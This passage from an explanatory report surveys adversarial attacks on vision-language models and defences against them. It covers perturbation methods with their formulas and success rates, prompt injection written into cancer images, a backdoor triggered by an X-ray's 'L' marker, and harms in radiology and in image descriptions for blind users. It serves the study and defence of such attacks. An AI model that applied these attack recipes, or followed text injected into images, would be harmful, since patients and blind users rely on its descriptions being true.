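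GDA would test purification differently from M-Attack-V2 because it is untargeted. It tries to destroy the evidence for a correct description, so a successful defence has to restore that description. The attacker has a model write a caption for the photograph, then uses CLIP to find the parts of the image that best match the caption. If M is the relevance of a pixel, M̄ the average relevance, ε the average budget and r the share of the budget spread evenly, the limit for that pixel is

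ε · ( r + (1 − r) · M/M̄ )

At the standard setting of ε = 8/255 and r = 0.2, this formula allows a pixel with three times the average relevance to change by about 21 levels, so the stated budget of 8/255 is an average rather than a cap. A defence guaranteed only against changes of up to 8 levels would not cover such an image.

GDA, using three CLIP surrogates and random changes to the input, succeeded on 81.7% of images against GPT-5.4, 80.0% against GPT-4o and 66.8% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A judge model counted an attack as successful if the description no longer matched the unaltered photograph.

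Since purification models are public, an attacker can include one in the attack, just as with JPEG. This takes much more computation because the gradient must pass through many denoising steps. The original DiffPure study tested such attacks on classifiers and reported that the defence held up well, but *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used a better attack and found the defence considerably weaker. Zhao and colleagues did not adapt M-Attack-V2 to DiffPure, so the bottom row of the table is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who expects purification.

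### Encoders trained on adversarial images

Another approach is to make the vision encoder itself less sensitive to perturbations. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the encoder throughout training and teaches it to withstand the attacks. The first well-known version for CLIP was TeCoA (2023), which uses photographs with class labels. With f_θ for the encoder, y for the correct class and L for the classification loss, it solves

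min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

The inner maximisation finds the perturbation that does the most damage within the budget. The outer minimisation adjusts the encoder's weights so that even this perturbation does little harm. TeCoA classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with the text vectors of the class names.

TeCoA adapts the encoder to one list of classes, while an MLLM also has to describe scenes, colours and relationships. FARE, which *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced, therefore does without labels. It keeps a copy f₀ of the original encoder and trains the new one to give a perturbed image the same vector that the original gave the clean image:

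min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² ]

Because the new vectors stay close to the old ones, a developer can put the encoder into LLaVA without retraining the language model. With an encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA withstood the attack in the paper's example and still wrote a good description. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) attributes TeCoA's weakness to overfitting and proposes a third method, which uses detailed captions instead of class names as guidance.

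All of these methods make the encoder perform somewhat worse on ordinary images. It learns to give the same vector to pictures that differ by no more than the budget, but some differences that small are real details, such as faint texture or low-contrast lettering. FARE reduces this decline in performance by imitating the original encoder, but does not eliminate it.

Adversarial training at 4/255 gives little assurance of protection at 16/255. The inner maximisation only searches for changes of up to 4 levels, so nothing in the training limits the effect of larger ones. In a linear model, four times the budget produces four times the shift in the output. A developer also cannot treat a 16-level change as four protected steps of 4 levels, because the training only protects the surroundings of ordinary photographs, and the photograph is no longer ordinary after the first step. The 2016 experiments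 with handwritten digits showed the same limit.

Training at a limit of 4/255 also covers only the range where transfer attacks are already weak against the commercial models that are hardest to attack. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on three GPT-6 models, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 13% to 20% of images at 4/255, 44% to 51% at 8/255 and 58% to 68% at 16/255. A developer could train at 16/255, but the encoder would have to ignore much larger differences between images, and its performance on ordinary images would fall further. Training at any such limit doesn't cover attacks that place text in a picture.

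### Randomised smoothing

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing gives a proof that a stronger attack on a classifier would fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The service makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small perturbation can only slightly change how often each label comes up, so a label with a large majority remains the most common.

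The guarantee uses the ordinary length of the perturbation, ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label comes up with probability p, greater than one half, the label cannot change as long as

‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose σ is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is very heavy noise, and p is 0.99. The guarantee then covers perturbations up to a length of 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values by 16/255 has a length of 24.3, and even at 4/255 the length is 6.1. To cover the larger one with the same majority, the noise would need a standard deviation of more than 10, about ten times the whole range from black to white. Attacks rarely use the full budget everywhere, but O-Attack's average perturbation, as Nie and colleagues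 measured it, would still have a length of about 17 in an image of this size.

Free text adds a further problem because the guarantee depends on a vote. The model may describe a hundred noisy copies of a market photograph in a hundred different sentences, so that none has a majority even if all are correct. The service could group the sentences by meaning, but it would need another model to judge which ones agree, and a sentence that describes the stalls correctly can still give the wrong number of people.

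The proof does apply to a fixed question with a short list of answers, such as whether the picture shows a weapon. The method therefore suits a moderation filter that outputs "safe" or "unsafe" better than a chatbot that writes descriptions. A description contains many claims, and each would need its own question and vote. The service could smooth the image vector instead of the text, but a limit on how far the vector moves does not guarantee a limit on what the language model writes.

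Smoothing also requires a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to certify a label, which would be impractical with a large commercial model. The model also has to recognise heavily noised images. Carlini and colleagues eased this problem in 2022 by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classification, much as DiffPure does, but the same formula still determines the radius of the guarantee.

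### Detecting series of similar queries

A company that runs a model can also check the images people send for signs of an attack. Query attacks, such as the second stage of AttackVLM, stand out because they submit hundreds of nearly identical images.

Blacklight (2022) detects the series of nearly identical pictures that an attacker sends by computing a short fingerprint of every incoming picture. It rounds the pixel values, converts overlapping stretches of them into codes and keeps a small selection of the codes. Two nearly identical pictures share many codes, so the service can find matches without comparing whole images. It can also search across accounts, so an attacker can't hide the series by splitting it between several accounts. Blacklight doesn't change the model's answers to ordinary pictures, but users who send frames from a video or repeatedly edit one photograph could set off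 false alarms.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) tested this approach against attackers who adapt. Their attacker first finds out how different two pictures must be to avoid detection, then chooses queries that are just different enough. On several image collections, this raised the success rate of query attacks from almost 0% to almost 100%.

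Even a perfect detector of repeated queries would not stop a pure transfer attack. O-Attack and GDA do all their computation on open models, so the service receives only the finished image, and if someone else submits it, the attacker sends the service nothing. Detection could hinder VISTA, which submits many partly covered versions of the same picture, but it worked nearly as well when it queried an open model instead.

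### Comparing several answers

Another check is to ask for the same description more than once under different conditions and look for disagreement. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) compared a classifier's label for the original image with its labels for copies that had fewer colours or less detail, and rejected the image if the labels differed too much. Warren He and colleagues broke the method the same year with an attack that produced the same false label on all the copies.

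Current attacks on chatbots pass mild versions of this check without adaptation. M-Attack-V2 succeeded against GPT-4o on 99% of images before JPEG compression and 97% afterwards. If both tests used the same 100 images, the model described something like the target both times for at least 96 of them, and the service would have found no clear contradiction between the two descriptions. Random crops would probably work little better than compression, since the attack is designed to survive them.

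A comparison with a strongly purified copy looks more promising. After 75 steps of DiffPure, the success rate on GPT-4o was 7%, so in at least 92 of 100 cases the description would have moved away from the target. The service could flag such changes and still describe ordinary pictures from the original, so users wouldn't lose the detail that purification removes. Nobody has measured how often purification changes the description of an unaltered photograph, so the false alarm rate is unknown. An attacker could also include the purified copy in the optimisation, as He and colleagues did with the simpler copies.

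A service can instead compare two models with different encoders. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, GDA succeeded on 55.4% of images when its surrogate was LLaVA's own CLIP encoder. The rate was 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2. One reason may be that models rely on different parts of a picture. Zhang and colleagues marked the fifth of each image that mattered most to LLaVA and the fifth that mattered most to its encoder. The overlap was 11.2% of the combined area, about what two randomly chosen fifths would give.

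However, the best attacks fool many models with the same image. On the 1,000 images that Nie and colleagues used, O-Attack succeeded 77.2% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 81.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so both models must have described the target for at least 58.8% of the images. The overlap between GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Lite, the most resistant model in the study, was still at least 26.4%. In those cases, comparing the two descriptions would seem to confirm the false one. Attackers can also add more kinds of encoder to their surrogates, as MPCAttack does with DINOv2 and InternVL3. When the models disagree, the operator can tell that something is wrong but not which description to trust, and has paid for two answers.

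### Tests against attackers who adapt

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial images. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The defended digit classifier of 2016 had already shown the same weakness.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against attackers who knew about them, but the tests were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry (2020) circumvented all 13 defences they examined, each of which had been tested this way. They found no single attack that worked on every defence. An evaluator therefore has to identify which part of a defence blocks attacks and design an attack against that part. A defence that survives a standard set of attacks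 may still fail against one designed for it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences that were meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In 2026 Nie and colleagues called for more rigorous testing of multimodal models, but they did not test any input defences themselves.

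Adversarial training has held up best among the practical defences against attacks designed to defeat them. Its developers test it with full access to the weights, which is more than an outsider has, and Athalye and colleagues did not break the main version they examined. Randomised smoothing needs no such test because its guarantee covers every attack up to a set perturbation size. However, both defences protect only against perturbations much smaller than those that work on commercial models. Compression, random resizing, feature squeezing and the detection of similar queries have all failed against adaptive attackers, and DiffPure lost much of its reported strength against them in tests on classifiers. Neither strong purification nor comparing models with different encoders has had a comparable test on commercial chatbots, although strong purification gave the best results against attacks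 that were not designed to defeat it.

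## Medical imaging

A false description of a scan can delay treatment or lead to unnecessary treatment. In a hospital, a radiologist normally looks at the same image, so an attack on the model does harm only if the radiologist misses the error. A patient who uploads a scan to a chatbot may have no such check. Researchers have made multimodal models misreport X-rays, CT scans and microscope slides, but only in experiments.

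### Where models read medical images

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and publishes a list of those that use AI, which it warns is incomplete. In 2025 it planned to look for ways to mark devices that contain foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* counts over 1,500 cleared AI devices, about 69% of them in radiology. Most look for particular findings and don't write text. Even DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which uses a foundation model and received clearance in September 2026, is a detection aid. It marks suspected abnormalities on the image, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, lists pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, among these abnormalities.

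Software that drafts reports is at an earlier stage in the United States. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had given a "breakthrough" designation to First Read, which drafts text for chest X-rays. The designation speeds up a device's review but does not allow its sale. Harrison.ai later received the designation for its report drafter, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) states that the device is for investigational use only. Modella AI has had one since January 2025 for a version of PathChat, an assistant that answers questions about pathology slides.

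a2z-Drafter, a product from a2z Radiology AI (2026) that is already certified in the European Union, detects 182 findings on CT scans. The hospital's reporting system can turn its list of findings into a draft report, and the physician must review the whole scan independently. The company does not describe the product as a multimodal language model, so attacks on such models may not apply to it.

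Much other use falls outside device regulation. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA regulates only a subset of health-care AI. HOPPR (2026) offers developers a vision-language model that turns chest X-rays into text, to use in their own applications. Patients also use general chatbots. Shaw Local's *Patients turning to AI chatbots for medical advice, risking dangerous missteps* (2026) cites a poll by the health-policy organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults had asked a chatbot about their health in the past year, though the figure does not show how many uploaded scans. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) covers ChatGPT's dedicated space for health records. An older OpenAI guide told developers that GPT-4 with vision was unsuitable for interpreting CT scans and that they shouldn't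 use it for medical advice.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper proposes rating risk by what the software does, from informing a user to acting on its own, and by the consequences of a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper is not guidance, that formal policy could take years, and that the agency has not settled which functions count as devices. Manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished device even if another company supplies the model inside it. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the agency as doubting that it would be practical to test a representative sample of such a device's inputs and outputs. Attacks make testing harder still, because a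 representative sample of hospital scans contains no adversarial ones.

### Billing fraud and forged tumours

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, asked who would gain from fooling a medical classifier. They gave the example of billing in the United States, where insurers pay according to diagnosis and treatment, and some doctors already choose the billing codes that pay best. If an insurer used a classifier to check that a skin lesion justified surgery, a dishonest clinic could add noise to the photograph until the classifier called the lesion malignant. A drug company could similarly alter scans in a clinical trial if an algorithm's reading of them decided the outcome.

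These attackers produce the images themselves, so they don't have to break into anything. They also have a reason to add noise rather than forge a picture, because anyone who later audits the claim sees an ordinary photograph of the patient's skin. In earlier experiments, Finlayson and colleagues attacked classifiers for eye disease, melanoma and pneumothorax. With access to the weights, they reduced accuracy to zero, and images they computed on a separately trained model also caused many errors.

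*CT-GAN* (2019), by Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, is often cited alongside this work but shows a different attack. They trained neural networks to insert realistic lung tumours into three-dimensional CT scans or remove real ones. Three radiologists then read 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with inserted tumours and judged 94% of those with removed tumours to be healthy. After learning of the manipulation, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the insertions and 87% of the removals in another set of scans.

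CT-GAN changed the anatomy shown in the scan rather than adding invisible noise to fool a model. The radiologists correctly described what they saw, but the images were false. The forgeries also deceived a lung-cancer screening program for the same reason. An adversarial perturbation affects only the software's answer and leaves the tumour visible to a person, so it is less dangerous wherever a radiologist reads the scan carefully.

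The study's findings on access apply more broadly. With a hospital's permission, a tester entered the CT scanner room and, in about half a minute, connected a small computer that intercepted scans being sent unencrypted to the image archive. An attacker with the same access could add an adversarial perturbation to a scan as easily as a fake tumour.

### Instructions written into cancer images

The first large test on multimodal language models used text instead of noise. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three for each of six types: CT, MRI and ultrasound images of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and microscope slides. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template, and they injected a text instruction to report the organ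 as healthy.

The study included only models that could name the organ in at least half of the images, which left Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. It excluded Gemini 1.5 because the model's safeguards prevented it from reading radiology images. The abstract reports 594 attacks, but the numbers used to calculate the rates below add up to 509.

| Model | Lesions missed, no injection | Lesions missed, with injection | Number of attacks |
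|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 162 |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 162 |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 104 |

Clusmann and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as roughly the difference between the two columns, so a lesion that the model would have missed anyway does not count as a success. By that measure, GPT-4o was the most vulnerable, at 67%, and Claude 3 Opus the least, at 33%. Few studies of attacks on free text make this correction. The rates without injection are rough because they come from only 54 answers per model, three for each image.

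The attackers placed the text in the user's message, in the image itself or in another image just before it. The first two placements worked on nearly all the models, though Claude 3.5 was somewhat less affected, and the third worked less well. Tiny or low-contrast text, which a person would easily overlook, was about as effective as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low contrast weakened the attack on the two Claude models, lowering the miss rate from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5. Claude 3's miss rate was higher than 14% without any injection, so the faint text probably had no effect on that model.

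The attack success rate also varied by image type, from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for microscope slides. Instructing the models to behave ethically reduced successful injections from 64.8% to 27.8% for Claude 3.5 but did not help the other three models. Having a second copy of the model check the first answer for malicious content did not help them either.

All four models are now more than two years old, and later versions may be less likely to follow such text. Some of the same researchers have since examined surgical uses in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026).

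### Perturbed X-rays and scans

In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) adapted transfer attacks to medical images. Their method, MedFocusLeak, is designed to produce a wrong but plausible diagnosis without altering the diseased area of the image.

The attacker first has a language model write the false diagnosis. A segmentation program outlines the region that matters for the real diagnosis, and the attack selects ten square patches outside it. The attack changes pixel values only in those patches, by at most 16/255, so that four CLIP encoders represent random crops of the scan similarly to crops of a target picture. The target picture starts as a white image with the false diagnosis written on it. This may work because CLIP responds strongly to written words.

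A second term draws the surrogate model's attention away from the diseased area. If M is 1 inside the patches and 0 elsewhere, and A_lesion and A_background are the amounts of attention on the two regions, the attacker solves, in simplified form,

minimise −cos( f(T(x + M·δ)), f(T(x_target)) ) + λ · log( A_lesion / A_background )

If 80% of the attention falls on the lesion and 20% on the background, the natural logarithm of the ratio between them is about 1.4. If the attack lowers the lesion's share to 40%, the logarithm falls to about −0.4. Without this term, the score on Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 0.46 to 0.27.

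The scores in the table come from a language model judge and cover two general open models and one medical model. The judge gives higher scores to answers that subtly change important diagnostic details, and lower scores to answers that get the type of scan wrong or add irrelevant content. Ghosh and colleagues tested 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound images and photographs of skin. The last column gives the similarity between the altered and original images, measured by a medical version of CLIP.

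| Attack | InternVL 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | BioMedLLaMA-Vision | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| AttackVLM | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| M-Attack | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| FOA-Attack | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| MedFocusLeak | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

For GPT-5, the paper's text gives only a combined score of 0.408 for MedFocusLeak. This appears to be the judge's score multiplied by the image similarity, which would put the judge's score at about 0.48. The text describes 0.408 as nearly double the best rival's combined score of 0.225, but the results table lists 0.33 for AttackVLM on the same model, so the lead is closer to a quarter.

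A larger problem is that the results include no scores for unaltered scans. Models often misread medical images without any attack, and a judge that looks for wrong diagnostic details could count those errors toward an attack's score. AnyAttack's results suggest that this happened. It succeeded on about 2% of everyday photographs with GPT-5.4 in tests by Nie and colleagues, yet scored 0.39 on medical images with GPT-5. The scores at smaller perturbation budgets fit the same explanation. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, MedFocusLeak scored 0.33 at 4/255, 0.34 at 8/255 and 0.46 to 0.48 at 16/255, so it reached most of its highest score with a very weak perturbation. The scores are still useful for comparing attacks, but they probably overstate how often an attack caused the wrong diagnosis.

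Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, also rated 30 images of each type. They gave MedFocusLeak an average of 3.94 for the harm done to the text, compared with 3.3 for FOA-Attack and 3.1 for M-Attack. In one published example, the report on a brain scan changed from a possible tumour to completely normal. In another, a possible harmless skin lesion became a suspected melanoma. Pathology slides are harder for MedFocusLeak to attack because tissue fills most of the image, leaving little background to alter. By contrast, slides were the easiest target in the study by Clusmann and colleagues, which used written instructions.

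*Medusa* (2025) attacks systems that look up similar medical cases before they write a report. The attack alters the image so that the search returns the wrong cases, and the language model then bases its report on them. In the published examples, such systems reported pneumonia or fluid in the lungs when the original X-ray showed no abnormality.

An attacker who can tamper with training data can also plant a hidden rule in a model. *BadToken* (2025) used such a rule to make a model add malicious advice whenever an X-ray carried the letter "L", a common marker for the patient's left side. The attack succeeded in 98% of tests on 50 images. It is not a black-box attack, and a hospital could not prevent it by protecting its image files.

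### From photographs to greyscale scans

M-Attack and FOA-Attack seem to change a model's answers about scans, but the alterations seem easier to see than in photographs. The interns gave FOA-Attack's images 1.5 for preserved quality, against 3.1 for M-Attack and 3.5 for MedFocusLeak. Scans have large, smooth dark areas in which noise stands out. Attacks on photographs also change the red, green and blue values separately. In a greyscale image the three values are equal, so separate changes appear as coloured speckle. A file that stores only one value per pixel cannot hold such changes, which leaves the attacker 50,176 values to alter in a 224 by 224 pixel image instead of 150,528.

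Hospital files differ from photographs in another way that affects the perturbation budget. They often store 4,096 or more brightness levels. Before a person or a model can use such a file, software usually selects a range of values, called the window, and spreads it over 256 levels. If the window has width W, a change of ε display levels corresponds to a change in the stored file of

ε · W / 255

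CT scanners measure density in Hounsfield units. A typical window is 1,500 units wide for the lungs and 400 wide for the soft tissue of the chest. A change of 16 gray levels in the soft-tissue window amounts to about 25 units. If the hospital's software prepares the scan with the lung window instead, the same change is only about 4 levels, and current attacks limited to 4 levels do poorly against the most resistant commercial models. A perturbation of 16 levels made for the lung window would grow to about 60 in the soft-tissue window, and a radiologist who switched between the two would probably notice it.

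An attacker who alters the stored file has to know or guess how the software will prepare it. A patient who uploads a screenshot to a chatbot has already fixed the window and reduced the image to 256 levels. Ghosh and colleagues state their perturbation budget on that scale, so their results apply more to such uploads than to files in a hospital archive.

### A collapsed lung reported as normal

In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly collapses. On an X-ray, the sign can be a single thin line at the edge of the lung, with no blood vessels visible beyond it. A severe case can be fatal without quick treatment. Suppose a model drafts the reports in an emergency department and someone wants it to call such an X-ray normal. Different attackers could have access to the file at different points.

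| Who alters the file | When | What would probably reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | Before handing over an image from another clinic | A new X-ray, or the other clinic's original |
| An intruder on the network | Between the X-ray machine and the archive | A digital signature made by the machine |
| A member of staff | In the archive | Access records, or a stored fingerprint of the original |
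| The maker of a malicious browser extension | During upload to an outside model | The unaltered copy in the archive |

Clusmann and colleagues name several of these routes, including unprotected discs from outside radiologists and browser extensions. Patients who are short of breath have little reason to hide the cause, but a diver or pilot who needs a medical certificate might. A staff member with access to the archive hardly needs a perturbation, because replacing the file with a healthy person's X-ray or editing the finished report would be simpler and would also mislead the radiologist. An intruder on the network has the same choice, as CT-GAN showed. Adding noise makes most sense for someone who expects the image to be inspected later and wants the error to look like the software's fault.

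Finlayson and colleagues suggested storing a fingerprint of each image, a short code computed from its contents, when it is captured. The hospital can recompute the code before the model reads the file. Any alteration since capture, including CT-GAN edits and hidden text, will change the code, so the hospital can detect tampering without knowing how the attack works. But it has to check the file before converting or resizing it, because those steps also change the code. The fingerprint cannot reveal changes a patient made before the hospital received the image.

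A separate detection program, such as the one from DeepHealth, might mark the pneumothorax even though the draft called the lungs normal. That disagreement would give the radiologist a reason to look again. However, perturbations can fool several models at once, and the published tests do not cover this combination. Purification with a diffusion model would be risky here, since it could erase the thin line along with the noise.

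The radiologist can check most directly by looking at the X-ray, where the line is still visible. An emergency doctor may also suspect a pneumothorax from sudden chest pain and weak breath sounds on one side, and question a normal report.

### When radiologists trust the software

The radiologist's check works less well if the software's answer influences what the radiologist sees. People tend to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, a habit called automation bias. Aidoc itself lists automation bias among the known risks of report drafting.

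In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
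| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

A second experiment is closer to the pneumothorax case. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists look for signs of lung cancer on 90 chest X-rays. Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of the abnormal cases for which the researchers had prepared a false "normal" result. When they saw that result and believed the hospital would keep it in the patient's file, they missed 33%. The rate was 26.7% when they believed the hospital would delete the result, and 20.7% when the software also drew a box around areas it flagged as suspicious on other images.

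Both studies were small, and participants in an experiment may read less carefully than they would with real patients. Neither study used a drafted report. A fluent draft might persuade a radiologist more than a single rating would, or it might give them more statements to disagree with. Harrison.ai reports that its drafts reduced reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. This weakens the safeguard if the radiologists spent less time looking at the images, but not if they only spent less time typing. The company also reports that its drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, so a working system may prevent more errors than it causes.

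### Attacks compared with ordinary errors

General-purpose models make many mistakes on medical images even without an attack. Early tests of GPT-4 with vision found it unreliable. The Radiological Society of North America published a researcher's warning about the model's "tendency for hallucinatory responses", and Health Imaging's *GPT-4 now has vision* describes a test on 100 chest X-rays in which it had limited success. *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025) used 50 difficult cases, on which specialists were right 83% of the time and GPT-5 was right 30% of the time. Later models have done better, and a test of difficult cases overstates the error rate in daily work.

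Clusmann and colleagues' figures allow a direct comparison, because they measured the same models with and without an attack. Let e be the ordinary miss rate, s the miss rate under attack and a the share of images that someone has attacked. The overall miss rate is

e + a · (s − e)

GPT-4o's miss rate without attacks (e) was 22%, and attacks succeeded 89% of the time (s). If one image in 10,000 were attacked, the overall miss rate would rise from 22% to 22.007%. Attacks would cause as many misses as ordinary errors only if about a third of all images were attacked. A hospital that wants to reduce the total number of missed tumours would therefore benefit far more from a more accurate model than from protection against attacks.

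That average understates the risk to a patient whom someone has singled out, whose chance of a miss rises from 22% to 89%. A radiologist who also reads the scan reduces the danger but does not remove it. Multiplying these rates by the 33% from the chest X-ray experiment suggests that the model and the radiologist would both miss the finding in about 7% of cases without an attack and 29% with one. These percentages are only illustrative because the two studies involved different images and tasks.

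Fraud is different because the attacker chooses which images to submit and can submit repeatedly. If an insurer's software approves claims without anyone looking at the photographs, the relevant figure is the success rate on the attacker's claims, which an average over all patients does not measure. Every successful attack also pays the attacker, unlike the insurer's ordinary errors, which affect honest and dishonest claims alike.

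## Image descriptions for blind and low-vision people

A blind person who asks a model what a photograph shows often cannot check the answer the way a radiologist can check a drafted report against the scan. An error can therefore easily go unnoticed and affect what the person does next. There appears to be no published attack on an accessibility app itself, so the evidence comes from studies of how blind people use image descriptions and from attacks on the kinds of models that such apps use.

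### The tools in 2026

Be My Eyes began in 2015 as an app that connected blind people with sighted volunteers by video call. In March 2026, it reported more than 1 million blind or low-vision users and over 10 million volunteers (Be My Eyes, 2026). About 16,000 new users join each month, according to Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation*. These figures cover the whole app, not only Be My AI, the automatic describer it launched in March 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4. Users send Be My AI a picture, receive a description and can ask further questions.

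Be My Eyes advertises Be My AI for reading labels and exploring new places. But OpenAI reported in its 2023 system card for GPT-4V that Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on Be My AI to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross a street. Aira, whose trained staff describe a user's surroundings through a phone camera, now also offers an AI describer. Its chief executive told Semafor in *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026) that Aira would keep its few hundred human agents because tasks such as counting the remaining stairs are still too hard for AI. By contrast, BriteAI's *AI Glasses for Vision* promises guidance at stairs, crosswalks and obstacles.

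Google's newest tool describes what is in view of an Android phone's camera (Digital Matters, *Guided Vision in Gemini Live*, 2026). Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses can do something similar without a handheld phone. *Meta AI glasses can now help blind users see the world* (Arora, 2026) describes a button that users can set to request a description of their surroundings, and a voice command that starts a Be My Eyes video call with a trusted friend or relative. Organisations for blind people have begun to give out such glasses. *Partnership gifts Ray-Ban Meta Glasses to blind veterans in Detroit* (Lindblom, 2026) reports a gift of 20 pairs.

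Microsoft's Seeing AI is older than most of these tools. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in the autumn of 2023 for *Misfitting With AI* (2024), and all of them used Seeing AI. At the time, it read text aloud, identified products and colours, and described scenes, but users could not ask it questions about a picture.

Users receive other descriptions without asking for them. Screen readers read aloud alternative text, or alt text, which is a description attached to an image on a web page. Page authors often leave it out, so Facebook built software that recognises faces, objects and themes in photographs and writes the alt text. *Automatic Alt-text* (2017) describes a two-week trial with about 9,000 people who used the iPhone's screen reader. When a site uses such software, an attacker who posts an altered picture does not have to wait for a blind person to submit it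 to a model.

### Captions that do not fit

MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, found that unexpected descriptions often did not make blind people suspicious. In a study for the 2017 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, they observed six blind Twitter users reading 14 tweets with captions from Microsoft's software. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had told the participants that an algorithm wrote the captions and that some would be false.

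In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that the country's best days were behind it. The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night, with a note that the software's confidence was low. One participant made sense of the caption and the text together by deciding that the man must be old. She had said that she only half trusted such captions and normally asked her daughter before sharing a picture, but she thought she would probably have shared this one. When a false caption about a tennis racquet accompanied an article on gay rights in Italy, another participant explained it by guessing that the player was gay.

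MacLeod and colleagues then tested caption wording online with 100 blind or visually impaired people. Some captions gave the chance that they were right and others the chance that they were wrong, in numbers or words. When a caption did not fit its tweet, average trust on a three-point scale was 1.8 if the wording stressed possible error and 2.0 if it stressed correctness, a small but statistically significant difference. The stated confidence was also sometimes badly wrong. For example, the software gave a 98% chance that a photograph of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse.

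Current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind on ordinary photographs, but targeted attacks produce such captions. A sighted user would notice at once if a description replaced a politician with a skateboarder, but these participants could not, and they used the surrounding text to make the false caption plausible. Today's longer descriptions may be even more persuasive. One person Alharbi and colleagues interviewed worried that users would believe Be My AI more readily because its answers sound human.

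### How blind people check an answer

Experienced users are less credulous than the Twitter study might suggest. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) had 16 blind or low-vision people keep a two-week diary while using an app the researchers had built on a Microsoft model. The participants submitted 316 photographs and rated each description. Their average trust was 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 was meant to show that they would very likely act on the description. In 38 cases, they photographed something they already knew, such as a full kitchen sink, to test the app.

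They also took 78% of the photographs in homes, where they usually knew a good deal about what was in front of the camera. But they sometimes acted on the description alone. One woman who wanted to be alone in a chapel concluded that it was empty because the description mentioned no people. A man photographed a hotel bed to avoid having to check by touch whether his roommate was in it. Both relied on what the description left out, so an attack that only removed a person from the description would have been enough to mislead them.

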